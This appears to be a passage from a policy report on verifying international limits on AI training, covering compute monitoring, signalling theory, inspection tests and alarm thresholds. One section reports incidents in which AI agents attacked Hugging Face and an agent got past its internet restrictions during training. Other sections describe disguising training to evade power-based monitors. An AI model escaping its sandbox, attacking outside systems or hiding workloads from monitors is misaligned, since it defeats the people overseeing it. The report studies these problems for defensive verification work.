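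A licence lock reverses the usual dependence of verifier on prover, because a prover that expelled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips unless it could break the lock. Many states would refuse to give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest either requiring several parties to approve any enforcement or letting the prover issue the licences while the verifier watches. States would accept the second version more easily, but the prover could stop the verifier from watching and keep issuing licences, so this version would fail the refusal test.

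Some checks need permission only from other countries. If the prover buys its chips or cooling equipment abroad, the suppliers can keep sharing their sales records even if the prover objects. These records mainly help find hidden data centres, and they help much less against a state that makes its own chips. An agreement could also include a rule like Article X for satellites, but negotiators would have to define concealment carefully, because every data centre has a roof and encrypts some of its traffic for ordinary reasons.

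### What satellites and power data can show

After a refusal, the verifier would rely heavily on what it could see from outside. Besides waste heat, satellites can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and software can compare their images to detect small changes. Together, these observations could reveal an unlisted data centre, show that a declared one is expanding, or indicate roughly how big it is. They could still miss sites that are underground, disguised or very small.

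Baker and colleagues warn that there is "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. Opening a silo door shows whether there is a missile inside, but removing the roof of a data centre would show only racks of chips, which look the same whatever they are computing.

Power use narrows the possibilities a little. In the earlier example, a data centre performed 6.16 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If outsiders misjudged its power use by 20 percent, their estimate could be off by about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than the limit for a whole undeclared run. Even a perfect power reading would not show whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

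Outside readings are better at showing that a site is nearly idle. If a data centre built for 100,000 chips gives off almost no heat and draws almost no power for three months, it cannot have completed a large training run in that time. Satellite and power data could therefore do a lot to verify a shutdown agreement, even without the prover's help, but very little to verify an agreement about what a working site may compute.

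## Telling costly signals from cheap ones

A prover that keeps inspectors out may still try to look trustworthy by publishing a promise, suspending a training run or opening a different site. These steps would not show directly what its chips had computed, but they might show whether it means to comply. Such a step is evidence of compliance if violators are less likely than compliers to take it, just as refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation if violators refuse more often.

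### When an act separates compliers from violators

The condition comes from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which models an employer who cannot tell how productive job applicants are until after hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y, in effort as well as money, and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y*, and 1 to everyone else.

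The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

For an agreement, the equivalent condition is:

cost to a complier < value of the verifier's trust < cost to a violator

Suppose the verifier's trust is worth 10 to any prover, perhaps because the other side would then sell it more chips.

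- If an act costs a complier 4 and a violator 15, the complier gains 6 by doing it and the violator would lose 5. Only compliers do it, so it is informative.
- If it costs both of them 8, both gain 2 and both do it. The verifier learns nothing, although the prover has spent 8.
- If it costs a complier 4 and a violator 8, both still do it. The costs differ, but the violator's is too low to put it off.

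The act that costs both of them 8 is a cheap signal in the sense used here, however large the bill.

Demanding a bigger sacrifice than necessary is wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 gives the employer no new information and costs the productive workers another 0.3 each. Productive workers can even end up worse off than if nobody signalled. If a quarter of workers are less productive and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.75. With a threshold of 1.2, the productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.6 on education, which leaves them 1.4. A verifier that already trusts most provers could likewise harm the honest ones by insisting on proof of good faith.

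### From costs to a likelihood ratio

In Spence's example the separation is perfect, so the act would rule out a violation. Real provers' costs vary, and the verifier can only guess at them. Suppose violators' costs range evenly from 5 to 25 and compliers' costs range from 0 to 8. If trust is worth 10, every complier acts, and so does the quarter of violators whose cost is below 10. The act then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so observing it lowers a 20 percent probability of violation to about 6 percent.

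If trust is worth 20, three quarters of violators act, so the ratio rises to 0.75 and the probability falls only to about 16 percent. A verifier that offers a bigger reward for looking trustworthy therefore learns less from the provers who claim the reward.

Not acting is also evidence of a violation. Suppose a tenth of all provers would decline for some unrelated reason, such as a dispute at home. With trust worth 10 again, 77.5 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliers would fail to act, a ratio of 7.75. The probability of a violation would rise from 20 percent to about 66 percent. As with refusals, that figure depends heavily on how often provers decline for innocent reasons.

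### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, had already made a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis used "signals" for statements of intention that an actor can make at little cost, and "indices" for evidence that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Later writers mostly call these cheap talk and costly signals.

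Spence borrowed both words but used them differently. His indices are attributes a person cannot choose to change, such as age, and his signals are attributes a person can change at some cost, such as education. Readers of both literatures have to check which meaning a writer intends.

Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. The heat from a data centre is close to an index, because heavy computing produces heat whatever the operator claims. But heat is reliable evidence only while it is hard to fake. An operator could make an idle site look busy by running useless calculations, but making a busy site look idle is much harder because the heat has to go somewhere. A cold site is therefore better evidence of idleness than a warm site is of useful work.

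### When talk is informative

Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want roughly the same thing. In Crawford and Sobel's model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth, so it never reveals everything it knows. The report can be more precise when their preferences are more alike.

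Suppose the danger of a training run is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the prover knows it. The verifier wants safeguards that match the danger, and the prover always wants them 10 points lower. If the verifier believed exact figures, a prover whose run had a danger of 80 would report 70. The verifier would learn to add 10, the prover would then report 60, and soon the verifier would learn nothing from exact figures.

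A vaguer report can be credible. If the prover says only whether the danger is above or below 70, the verifier can set safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A prover with a danger of exactly 70 wants safeguards of 60, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Any prover below 70 prefers 35 and any prover above it prefers 85, so neither gains by lying. If the prover wanted safeguards 5 points below the danger level instead of 10, it could credibly report one of three ranges. If it wanted them 25 or more points below, no report about the danger would be credible.

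*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but nothing when their interests are directly opposed. The statement "We are complying" conveys little, because compliers and violators both want it to be believed. A warning that a malfunctioning AI system is attacking foreign computers can be more informative, because neither government would want the other to mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up could therefore be useful even if nobody can verify the messages sent through it.

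Talk can also be informative because of how the other side may react. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat that requires no sacrifice to make may still damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has reason not to risk making one. By this reasoning, if a government privately warns that it will leave an AI agreement unless the other side admits inspectors, it probably means it.

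### Four ways to pay

States have long needed to show that they mean what they say. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested in the 1950s that the United States could make its promises to defend distant allies more believable by limiting its freedom to back down.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader can tie their hands by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Sinking costs means spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every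 real case.

Tying hands can both commit a state, by changing what it will later find worthwhile, and signal what it already wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that scholars now typically treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. A treaty with heavy penalties might keep even a tempted state honest, so the verifier would have less need to know its intentions.

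Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, two of which earlier theory had not distinguished.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | If the sender keeps its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | It still loses the money | Building a military base in an ally's country |
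| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public threat that voters will remember |
| Installment costs | Later | It still pays | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Moving families away before a possible war |

Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. Quek estimates that maintaining an American nuclear base in a NATO country costs about $260 million a year, while the special infrastructure for holding the weapons at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total. An observer who counted only the construction would miss most of what the United States was paying to show its commitment. Installment costs such as maintenance are easier to escape, though, because the sender can stop paying.

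Reducible costs may explain why some fairly inexpensive gestures work. When John F. Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel from its base at Guantanamo. The evacuation made a war less costly to fight without improving the American chances of winning it. One of the last pieces of intelligence that Khrushchev received before he proposed a settlement on 26 October was a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He also had a report that American forces were on high alert, so his proposal cannot be attributed to the hospital report alone.

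### Signals meant to reassure

Most of this theory is about threats, but a verifier needs reassurance, and the available signals differ. A resolved state that publicly commits to a threat suffers no penalty if it carries the threat out, but a peaceful state that scraps weapons to reassure a rival is left with fewer weapons, and it will regret this if the rival turns out to be aggressive.

Spending money is also less useful for reassurance than for showing resolve. In a crisis, sunk costs can distinguish a resolved state from an unresolved one, because the resolved state cares more about the outcome and will pay more to get it. But a violator may value the verifier's trust more than a complier does, because trust gives it cover for a secret project. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a complier and 20 to a violator, and a gesture costs either of them 12. Only the violator will make the gesture,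 so making it would be evidence of cheating.

A state sends a better signal when it gives up something that a violator would particularly need. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would risk it. He interprets Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War this way. They included Mikhail Gorbachev's promise in December 1988 to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, which a leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been unlikely to make.

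For AI, a state might put some of its chips under a lock that it cannot open alone. Suppose a complier loses 2 and a violator loses 3 for each tenth of their chips they lock up, and both again gain 10 from being trusted. If the required share is two tenths, the complier loses 4 and the violator 6, so both would lock up their chips. At six tenths they would lose 12 and 18, so neither would. At four tenths they would lose 8 and 12, so only the complier would.

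The value of a reassuring act also depends on its timing. A state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to seem harmless until it does. A state that is behind in AI could give up little by accepting limits on training runs it can't yet carry out, then leave the agreement when the limits begin to constrain it. The verifier should estimate how much the prover gives up at the time of the act, and repeat the estimate when the prover's abilities change.

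### How people read costly signals

Experiments suggest that people send costly signals roughly as the theory predicts but do not always interpret them that way. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had participants play a signalling game for real rewards, online and in a laboratory. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal. Receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid, even though the game had a single separating solution in which payment should have been informative.

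Quek's later study varied the cost of the signal. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They all read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each participant saw only one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

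| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only if the country could recover that cost. With the other mechanisms, low-cost threats were rated slightly less believable than free ones, though the differences could be due to chance. High-cost threats were more believable than free ones with every mechanism except installments, where the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

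The top scores in the table need careful reading, because comparisons within a row are sounder than comparisons between rows. All four free threats describe the same situation, in which a country incurs no cost, yet their average scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. This 1.34-point gap presumably comes mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for every mechanism except reducible costs.

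Many people also believed threats that cost nothing. In the version with sunk costs, 54 percent of participants found the free threat credible. In the 2016 experiments, free threats deterred 51 percent of the internet players who received them and 56 percent of the laboratory players.

Other survey experiments, by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, found that both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. One of these included political elites, who responded much as the public did, so ordinary participants can probably stand in for officials to some extent. But all these studies tested threats of war, and none asked participants to judge whether a state was hiding a data centre. The later survey also told participants exactly what costs the sender had borne. A real verifier would have to estimate those costs, so it should write down its estimates and calculate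 a ratio before it relies on an impression.

### Promises and pauses by AI companies

In 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI. It treated Anthropic's delay in releasing its Claude model as an example of installment costs. Anthropic had waited until another company released a similarly capable product, and so gave up some of the benefit of being early. Such acts are hard to interpret from outside, because a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited, and would have given up almost nothing. CSET warned that signals can be noisy and involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security.

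CSET also noted that private companies lead much of the work on AI and may have different aims from their governments. A signal is informative about whoever bears its cost. If a government offers a private company's data centre for inspection, the company risks its trade secrets while the government gains the trust. The offer may therefore cost the government very little, even though the access is valuable.

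A company can publish a safety policy at almost no cost. The policy can constrain the company if customers, staff or regulators would punish a breach, but the company can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards its models need. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

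The old pledge was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, since the company could withdraw it when keeping it became a burden. Openly removing it makes future restraint less likely, but also gives some reason to believe what remains in the policy, because a company that meant to break its pledge secretly would have done better to leave the text alone and avoid the criticism. The remaining promises are still reliable only to the extent that changing them would hurt the company.

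Signing the voluntary White House Accord distinguishes careful companies from careless ones even less. Admitting embedded evaluators is a somewhat better signal, because a company with something to hide risks more by doing so.

Several companies also paused work in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for what it does. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

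In September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use in which they could operate tools.

The companies themselves lost time by pausing. A careful company gains safeguards it wants during a pause, while a careless one just falls behind, so pausing should be evidence of care. These pauses are weaker evidence because they followed serious incidents, after which even a careless company might have stopped to avoid lawsuits or new laws. If 95 percent of careful companies and 80 percent of careless ones would pause after such an incident, the likelihood ratio for carelessness is about 0.84, which hardly changes the verifier's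 estimate. A long pause before any incident would be much stronger evidence of care.

Outsiders also had to take most of this on trust. A company that suspends one training run can use the same chips for other work, so satellite images and electricity readings may show no change. Unless somebody checks, a company can announce a suspension without bearing the cost of one. It is easier to see that a company has not released a product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Customers could confirm that the model was not on the market, but not whether OpenAI still used it internally.

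### Inspections and hardware changes

Accepting an intrusive inspection can produce the costs of 4 and 15 in the opening example. Suppose that any prover loses 4 by exposing its secrets, inspectors would detect 55 percent of violations, and a violator loses another 20 if caught. A complier's cost is 4, and a violator's expected cost is 4 + 0.55 × 20 = 15. If the inspectors would detect only 20 percent of violations, the violator's expected cost is 8, which is less than the 10 that trust is worth, so it will accept the inspection.

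With these figures, inspectors must detect more than 30 percent of violations before a prover's consent is evidence of compliance. A state that readily invites poorly equipped inspectors reveals little about whether it is complying. A compliant state might also refuse good inspectors because it values its legitimate military secrets at 12, and its refusal would look the same as a violator's.

Irreversible hardware changes can better distinguish honest provers from those planning a secret training run. An operator that only wants to answer customers' questions loses little by accepting slow links between its groups of chips, while one that plans a large training run can no longer use those chips for it. The signal is stronger when the change is harder to undo, since a prover that could reconnect the cables in a weekend would lose little by agreeing, even if it planned to train.

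Destroying chips is irreversible but may be a weaker signal than it seems. At $30,000 each, 10,000 new chips cost everyone $300 million, but a violator with another 100,000 in an undeclared warehouse could easily spare them. A prover might also choose old chips it was about to replace. To judge how much the prover gave up, inspectors would need to know the type, age and condition of the chips, and roughly how many others it has.

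### What signals leave unchecked

Signals are evidence about intentions, but the claims in an agreement are about facts. A president may sincerely want to comply while an army laboratory runs a project that the president knows nothing about. A pause or a promise does not show that there are no hidden data centres. In the table of claims, signals would fill few cells, if any. The verifier should use them to adjust its initial estimate of the probability of a violation, before it considers what the mechanisms found.

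A verifier can also double-count signals. If a government publishes a promise, pauses a run and invites inspectors in the same month, a single leadership decision probably produced all three, so they count as one source.

An exception arises when the costs add up. If trust is worth 10 and each of three acts costs a violator 4, the violator would perform any one of them to gain trust, but not all three, which would cost 12. If a complier could do all three for 6, the package would separate compliers from violators although no single act does. The verifier should therefore judge the package as one act, by its total cost.

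### Making a cheap statement worth something

Declarations cost almost nothing to write, and yet most verification starts with them. They become informative when another layer can expose a lie. Suppose a false declaration earns a violator 10 if the verifier believes it and costs the violator 30 if the verifier exposes it. If the chance of exposure is q, the violator can expect to gain:

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

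A violator expects to lose by lying once q is above 25 percent. A check that exposes 30 percent of false declarations gives a violator an expected loss of 2. If the same check wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest provers, who then suffer the same penalty, an honest prover still expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. Honest provers will therefore declare and violators will not, even though the check misses 70 percent of lies.

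*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such statements between two extremes in economic theory, one where people can withhold information but cannot lie and one where they can lie freely. Specific statements are further from free lying than vague ones because other layers have more ways to contradict them. No inspection could disprove "We train responsibly", but the prover's meters, logs and engineers could contradict "This site used 6.16 × 10^26 operations between 1 January and 31 March".

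The calculation assumes that the violator expects to be penalized if its lie is exposed. If it thinks the other side would overlook a false declaration to save a trade deal, the effective penalty might be 5 instead of 30, and the verifier would have to expose two thirds of lies to deter them. The calculation also assumes that the violator cares enough about the penalty to be deterred. If a secret run is worth 100 to the violator, a 30 percent chance of losing 30 will not stop it from lying, and the verifier has to rely on the check to find the run.

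## Testing the layers and acting when they disagree

A verifier can test whether its checks would catch a secret training run by having someone stage one. The inspectors know that tests happen but not when, so they have to treat every case as real. The testers know what they hid, so they can count what the inspectors miss, which is impossible with real violations because nobody tells the verifier about the ones it missed.

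When the parties are rival states, a prover caught with a real secret run might claim that it was a test. To prevent this, the testers can give both sides a sealed description of each planted violation beforehand and open it after the inspectors have reported.

Every layer should be tested on the same planted violations. Testing each layer on a different set would give its miss rate but not show whether the layers miss the same things. It takes hundreds of planted violations to show that layers rarely fail together, but far fewer can show that they often do. Suppose two layers each miss 10 of 50 planted violations. If they err independently, about 2 will get past both. If 8 get past both, coincidence is a poor explanation, since it would produce that much overlap less than once in 1,000 such tests.

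### Fake weapons and doctored samples

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test of this kind. In 1967 inspectors watched four American plants take apart 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes made from training weapons and conventional munitions. Almost all the inspectors were serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry.

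With the least access, 49 percent of the inspectors' judgements were correct, fewer than the 56 percent they would have got right by calling all 72 weapons real. With the most access, which included X-ray pictures of the weapons, 81 percent were correct. Teams of four did about as well as teams of two.

The inspectors also analysed uranium and plutonium from the weapons. In 187 of 504 sample operations, laboratory staff secretly swapped the material or altered the equipment. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment broke down or the staff made mistakes. Three professional scientists then repeated part of the work with the same uranium samples and caught none.

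Larger teams and better chemists did not help much because every team worked in a laboratory that the host controlled. The planted samples exposed this shared cause of failure. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory under their complete control. Much the same reasoning supports re-running AI training on a secure cluster instead of on the prover's computers.

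### Exercises between states

Britain and Norway have jointly practised verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, but they began by swapping roles. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear state, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, a fictional state without nuclear weapons.

On the first visit, in December 2008, the two teams negotiated what the inspection would cover and toured the facilities, according to the UK government. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the inspectors followed the dismantlement of one notional warhead on the second visit, in June 2009. Britain took over the role of Torland in 2010.

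Such an exercise can show where procedures break down, for example when a safety rule keeps inspectors away from something they need to see. But one dismantlement isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. Repeating an exercise with different people helps more. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) describes six smaller exercises with students from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. Researchers used them to study what gives people confidence in an inspection.

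Tests should measure confidence and accuracy separately, because inspectors can trust a host who is cheating or distrust one who isn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence could be disrupted. A regime could therefore fail after a misunderstanding even if its instruments worked.

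### Attacking the hardware

Britain and Norway also designed an information barrier together, a device that takes readings from a secret object and displays only an unclassified result, such as a pass or a fail. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass, so each side has a reason to attack the device before relying on it.

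Network taps and secure chips for AI need the same testing. Specialists from both sides can start by reviewing the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a gateway that would record a time and a short identifying string for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The design is schematic, so reviewers can look for flaws before anyone pays to manufacture the gateway.

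Even if a design is sound, the manufacturer may not have followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design is an open problem. The verifier can also open a random sample of devices, and testers can alter some devices beforehand to see how many of the changes the reviewers recognise. If 1 in 100 devices has an illicit change, the verifier must open about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, or about 600 if the reviewers spot only half of the changes.

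Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could look for weaknesses. An intelligence agency that finds a weakness in a rival's equipment may prefer to keep it secret and use it, so a public contest, or at least a reward for disclosure, would also be useful.

### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

Without planted violations, a verifier can still roughly estimate how many violations two inspectors missed by comparing what they found. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains how software engineers borrowed this method from biologists, who catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones are in the next catch.

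If the first inspector finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and both lists share some of them, then:

total errors ≈ n₁ × n₂ / number on both lists

Suppose two inspectors separately check a national inventory of AI chips. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second inspector therefore found 60 percent of the first one's errors. If the second inspector found the same share of all errors, the 24 on that inspector's list are 60 percent of the total, so the total is about 40. The two inspectors found 36 different errors between them, so about 4 remain.

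The estimate assumes that the inspectors err independently. If both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose an inventory has 100 errors, and each inspector misses 2 percent of the 50 easy ones and 38 percent of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 80, and about 67 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 95. Together they found 93 different errors, so they appear to have missed only 2 when they actually missed 7.

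The formula leaves out errors that neither inspector can see. If both inspectors rely on the same incomplete list, the estimate can therefore be too low and falsely reassuring. It is too high if the inspectors tend to find different errors.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of software inspectors and found that using a variant of the formula to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no such method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The estimates were substantially too low, so a verifier should treat the result as a minimum. The method also needs many findings to compare, so it suits inventory errors better than secret training runs, of which there may be one or none.

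### Trials of AI monitoring in 2026

Several recent tests have examined whether electrical readings can reveal hidden training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, including on models new to it.

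They then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they tested the software on a disguise it had not learned, it caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of them. For the fourth it caught between 48 and 88 percent, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a disguise that worked would delay the violator.

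In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software to recognize only the declared work and flag anything else. The software detected all 188 hidden training episodes that the trial scored, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That false-alarm figure is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour of declared inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The declared work also came from one small AI model, while a real data centre may run many.

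Kimpson deliberately produced a failure that may be the most useful result for a designer. Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of what the software learned from, but included it when setting the alarm threshold. The resulting monitor missed all 188 episodes and stayed silent during declared work, so nobody could have distinguished it from a good monitor by its alarms alone. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because the working monitor flagged 100 percent of that training and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent.

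The violation planted for such a check has to be about as hard to spot as the one the verifier fears. If an operator trained a model while the verifier was recording the declared work, the monitor could still flag ordinary training but miss a disguised run.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated readings to study whole-site power meters. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute observation. A day has 288 observations, so an honest site would set off nearly three false alarms a day. They therefore also combined each day's observations into a single decision, designed to falsely flag an honest site no more than once in 1,000 days. This still caught 87 percent of runs that used the strongest disguise they tried. But the simulated inference workloads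 came from their own untested model, and harmless work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

The two trials on real hardware used the same model of chip, hosted by the same company, and the same type of probe, so their agreement is weak evidence about other equipment. All three studies also tested a single kind of evidence. None ran a second layer, such as network taps, against the same hidden training. A designer would need such a test to measure how often two layers fail together.

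### How many alarms to require

Suppose a regime has six layers, each of which raises a false alarm in 2 percent of periods and detects half of violations. If the verifier accuses the prover whenever any layer raises an alarm, it will accuse an honest prover in 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11 percent, of periods. If each period is a month, it will make at least one false accusation in 77 percent of years.

Requiring two alarms cuts the figure to 0.6 percent of periods but lowers detection from 98 to 89 percent. The last column of the table shows the probability of a violation once the rule has been met, for a verifier who initially put that probability at 5 percent.

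| Alarms required | False accusations, per 100 honest periods | Violations detected | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 11 | 98 percent | 31 percent |
| At least 2 | 0.6 | 89 percent | 89 percent |
| At least 3 | 0.015 | 66 percent | Over 99 percent |

With these figures, two alarms seem enough to justify an accusation, while one seems to justify only asking questions. To accuse on any single alarm and still keep false accusations to 2 percent of periods, a verifier would have to cut each layer's false-alarm rate to about 0.34 percent, and the layers would then miss more violations.

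The false-alarm and detection calculations both assume that the layers err independently. If a fault in a shared computer sets off two layers in 1 percent of honest periods, on top of their separate errors, the two-alarm rule leads to false accusations in about 1.6 percent of honest periods instead of 0.6 percent.

Detection suffers more when layers miss the same violations. Suppose each layer catches 90 percent of easy violations and 10 percent of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. Each layer still detects half of all violations, but the two-alarm rule now catches only 56 percent of them. If a violator always picks the hard kind, the rule catches 11 percent.

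### When the other layers could not have seen it

When counting alarms, the verifier should consider only the layers that could have detected the suspected violation. If an engineer reports a hidden data centre, the verifier should ignore the absence of alarms from the meters and network taps at the declared sites.

With the same figures as before, one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.02 = 25. If no other layer could have detected the violation, the alarm raises its probability from 5 to 57 percent. If the five other layers could also have detected it and none raised an alarm, the probability is about 4 percent, slightly lower than before the alarm. A verifier that always waits for a second alarm would treat these two situations alike and would never act on a violation that only one layer can detect.

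A single alarm of the first kind should trigger a focused inspection by a method that could detect the violation. For the hidden data centre, the verifier could order new satellite images of the site, trace missing chips and ask to visit. Even if the engineer is usually reliable, a 57 percent chance of a violation is too low to justify a penalty, because 43 in 100 such penalties would fall on an innocent prover. For an alarm of the second kind, it would normally be enough to ask for an explanation and test the instrument.

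### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to inconclusive evidence, roughly in order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for clarification. Arms control treaties have often had a permanent commission of experts for this, which can settle misunderstandings and technical breaches before they become public disputes.
2. It investigates the suspicious site, organisation or activity more closely, for example by temporarily inspecting a larger random sample of chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA does something similar when it measures a nuclear plant's whole stock of material again, which is slow and expensive.
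3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A confidential test could reveal more than a pass or fail, and more people could read the declaration, beginning with the prover's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier could read the prover's code.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability, so that a prover can't build up a large violation from many doubtful ones.

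The second step also gives an honest prover a reason to keep good records, because an investigation takes up its time. The fourth step stops any violation running on the declared computers, but not one running in a hidden data centre.

One way to choose among these responses is to compare the harm of acting when there is no violation with the harm of failing to act when there is one. If a response would prevent harm H when there is a violation, and would cause harm C when there isn't, it is worth taking once the probability of a violation exceeds C / (C + H). Suppose H is 100. Asking a question, with a C of 1, is worthwhile above about 1 percent. A shutdown with a C of 50 is worthwhile above about 33 percent, and a penalty with a C of 400, because it might end the agreement, is worthwhile above 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and the two sides would argue about the real ones, but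 they could do so before anyone is accused.

The order won't suit every case. Asking first is polite and takes little effort, but it warns the prover. If the evidence consists of log files or portable equipment, the verifier may need to secure it before asking for an explanation. A consultative commission also needs deadlines, or the prover can keep answering questions until the forbidden run is finished.

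### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology facility. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 1980 the United States publicly asked whether the outbreak resulted from a violation. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals.

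Both explanations were plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people can catch it from infected meat. A leak from the facility would have caused a different form of the disease, because the victims would have inhaled the spores. The reports reaching the West were second-hand and did not establish which form the victims had. The convention gave nobody a right to inspect. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on the case, considered the meat explanation plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988.

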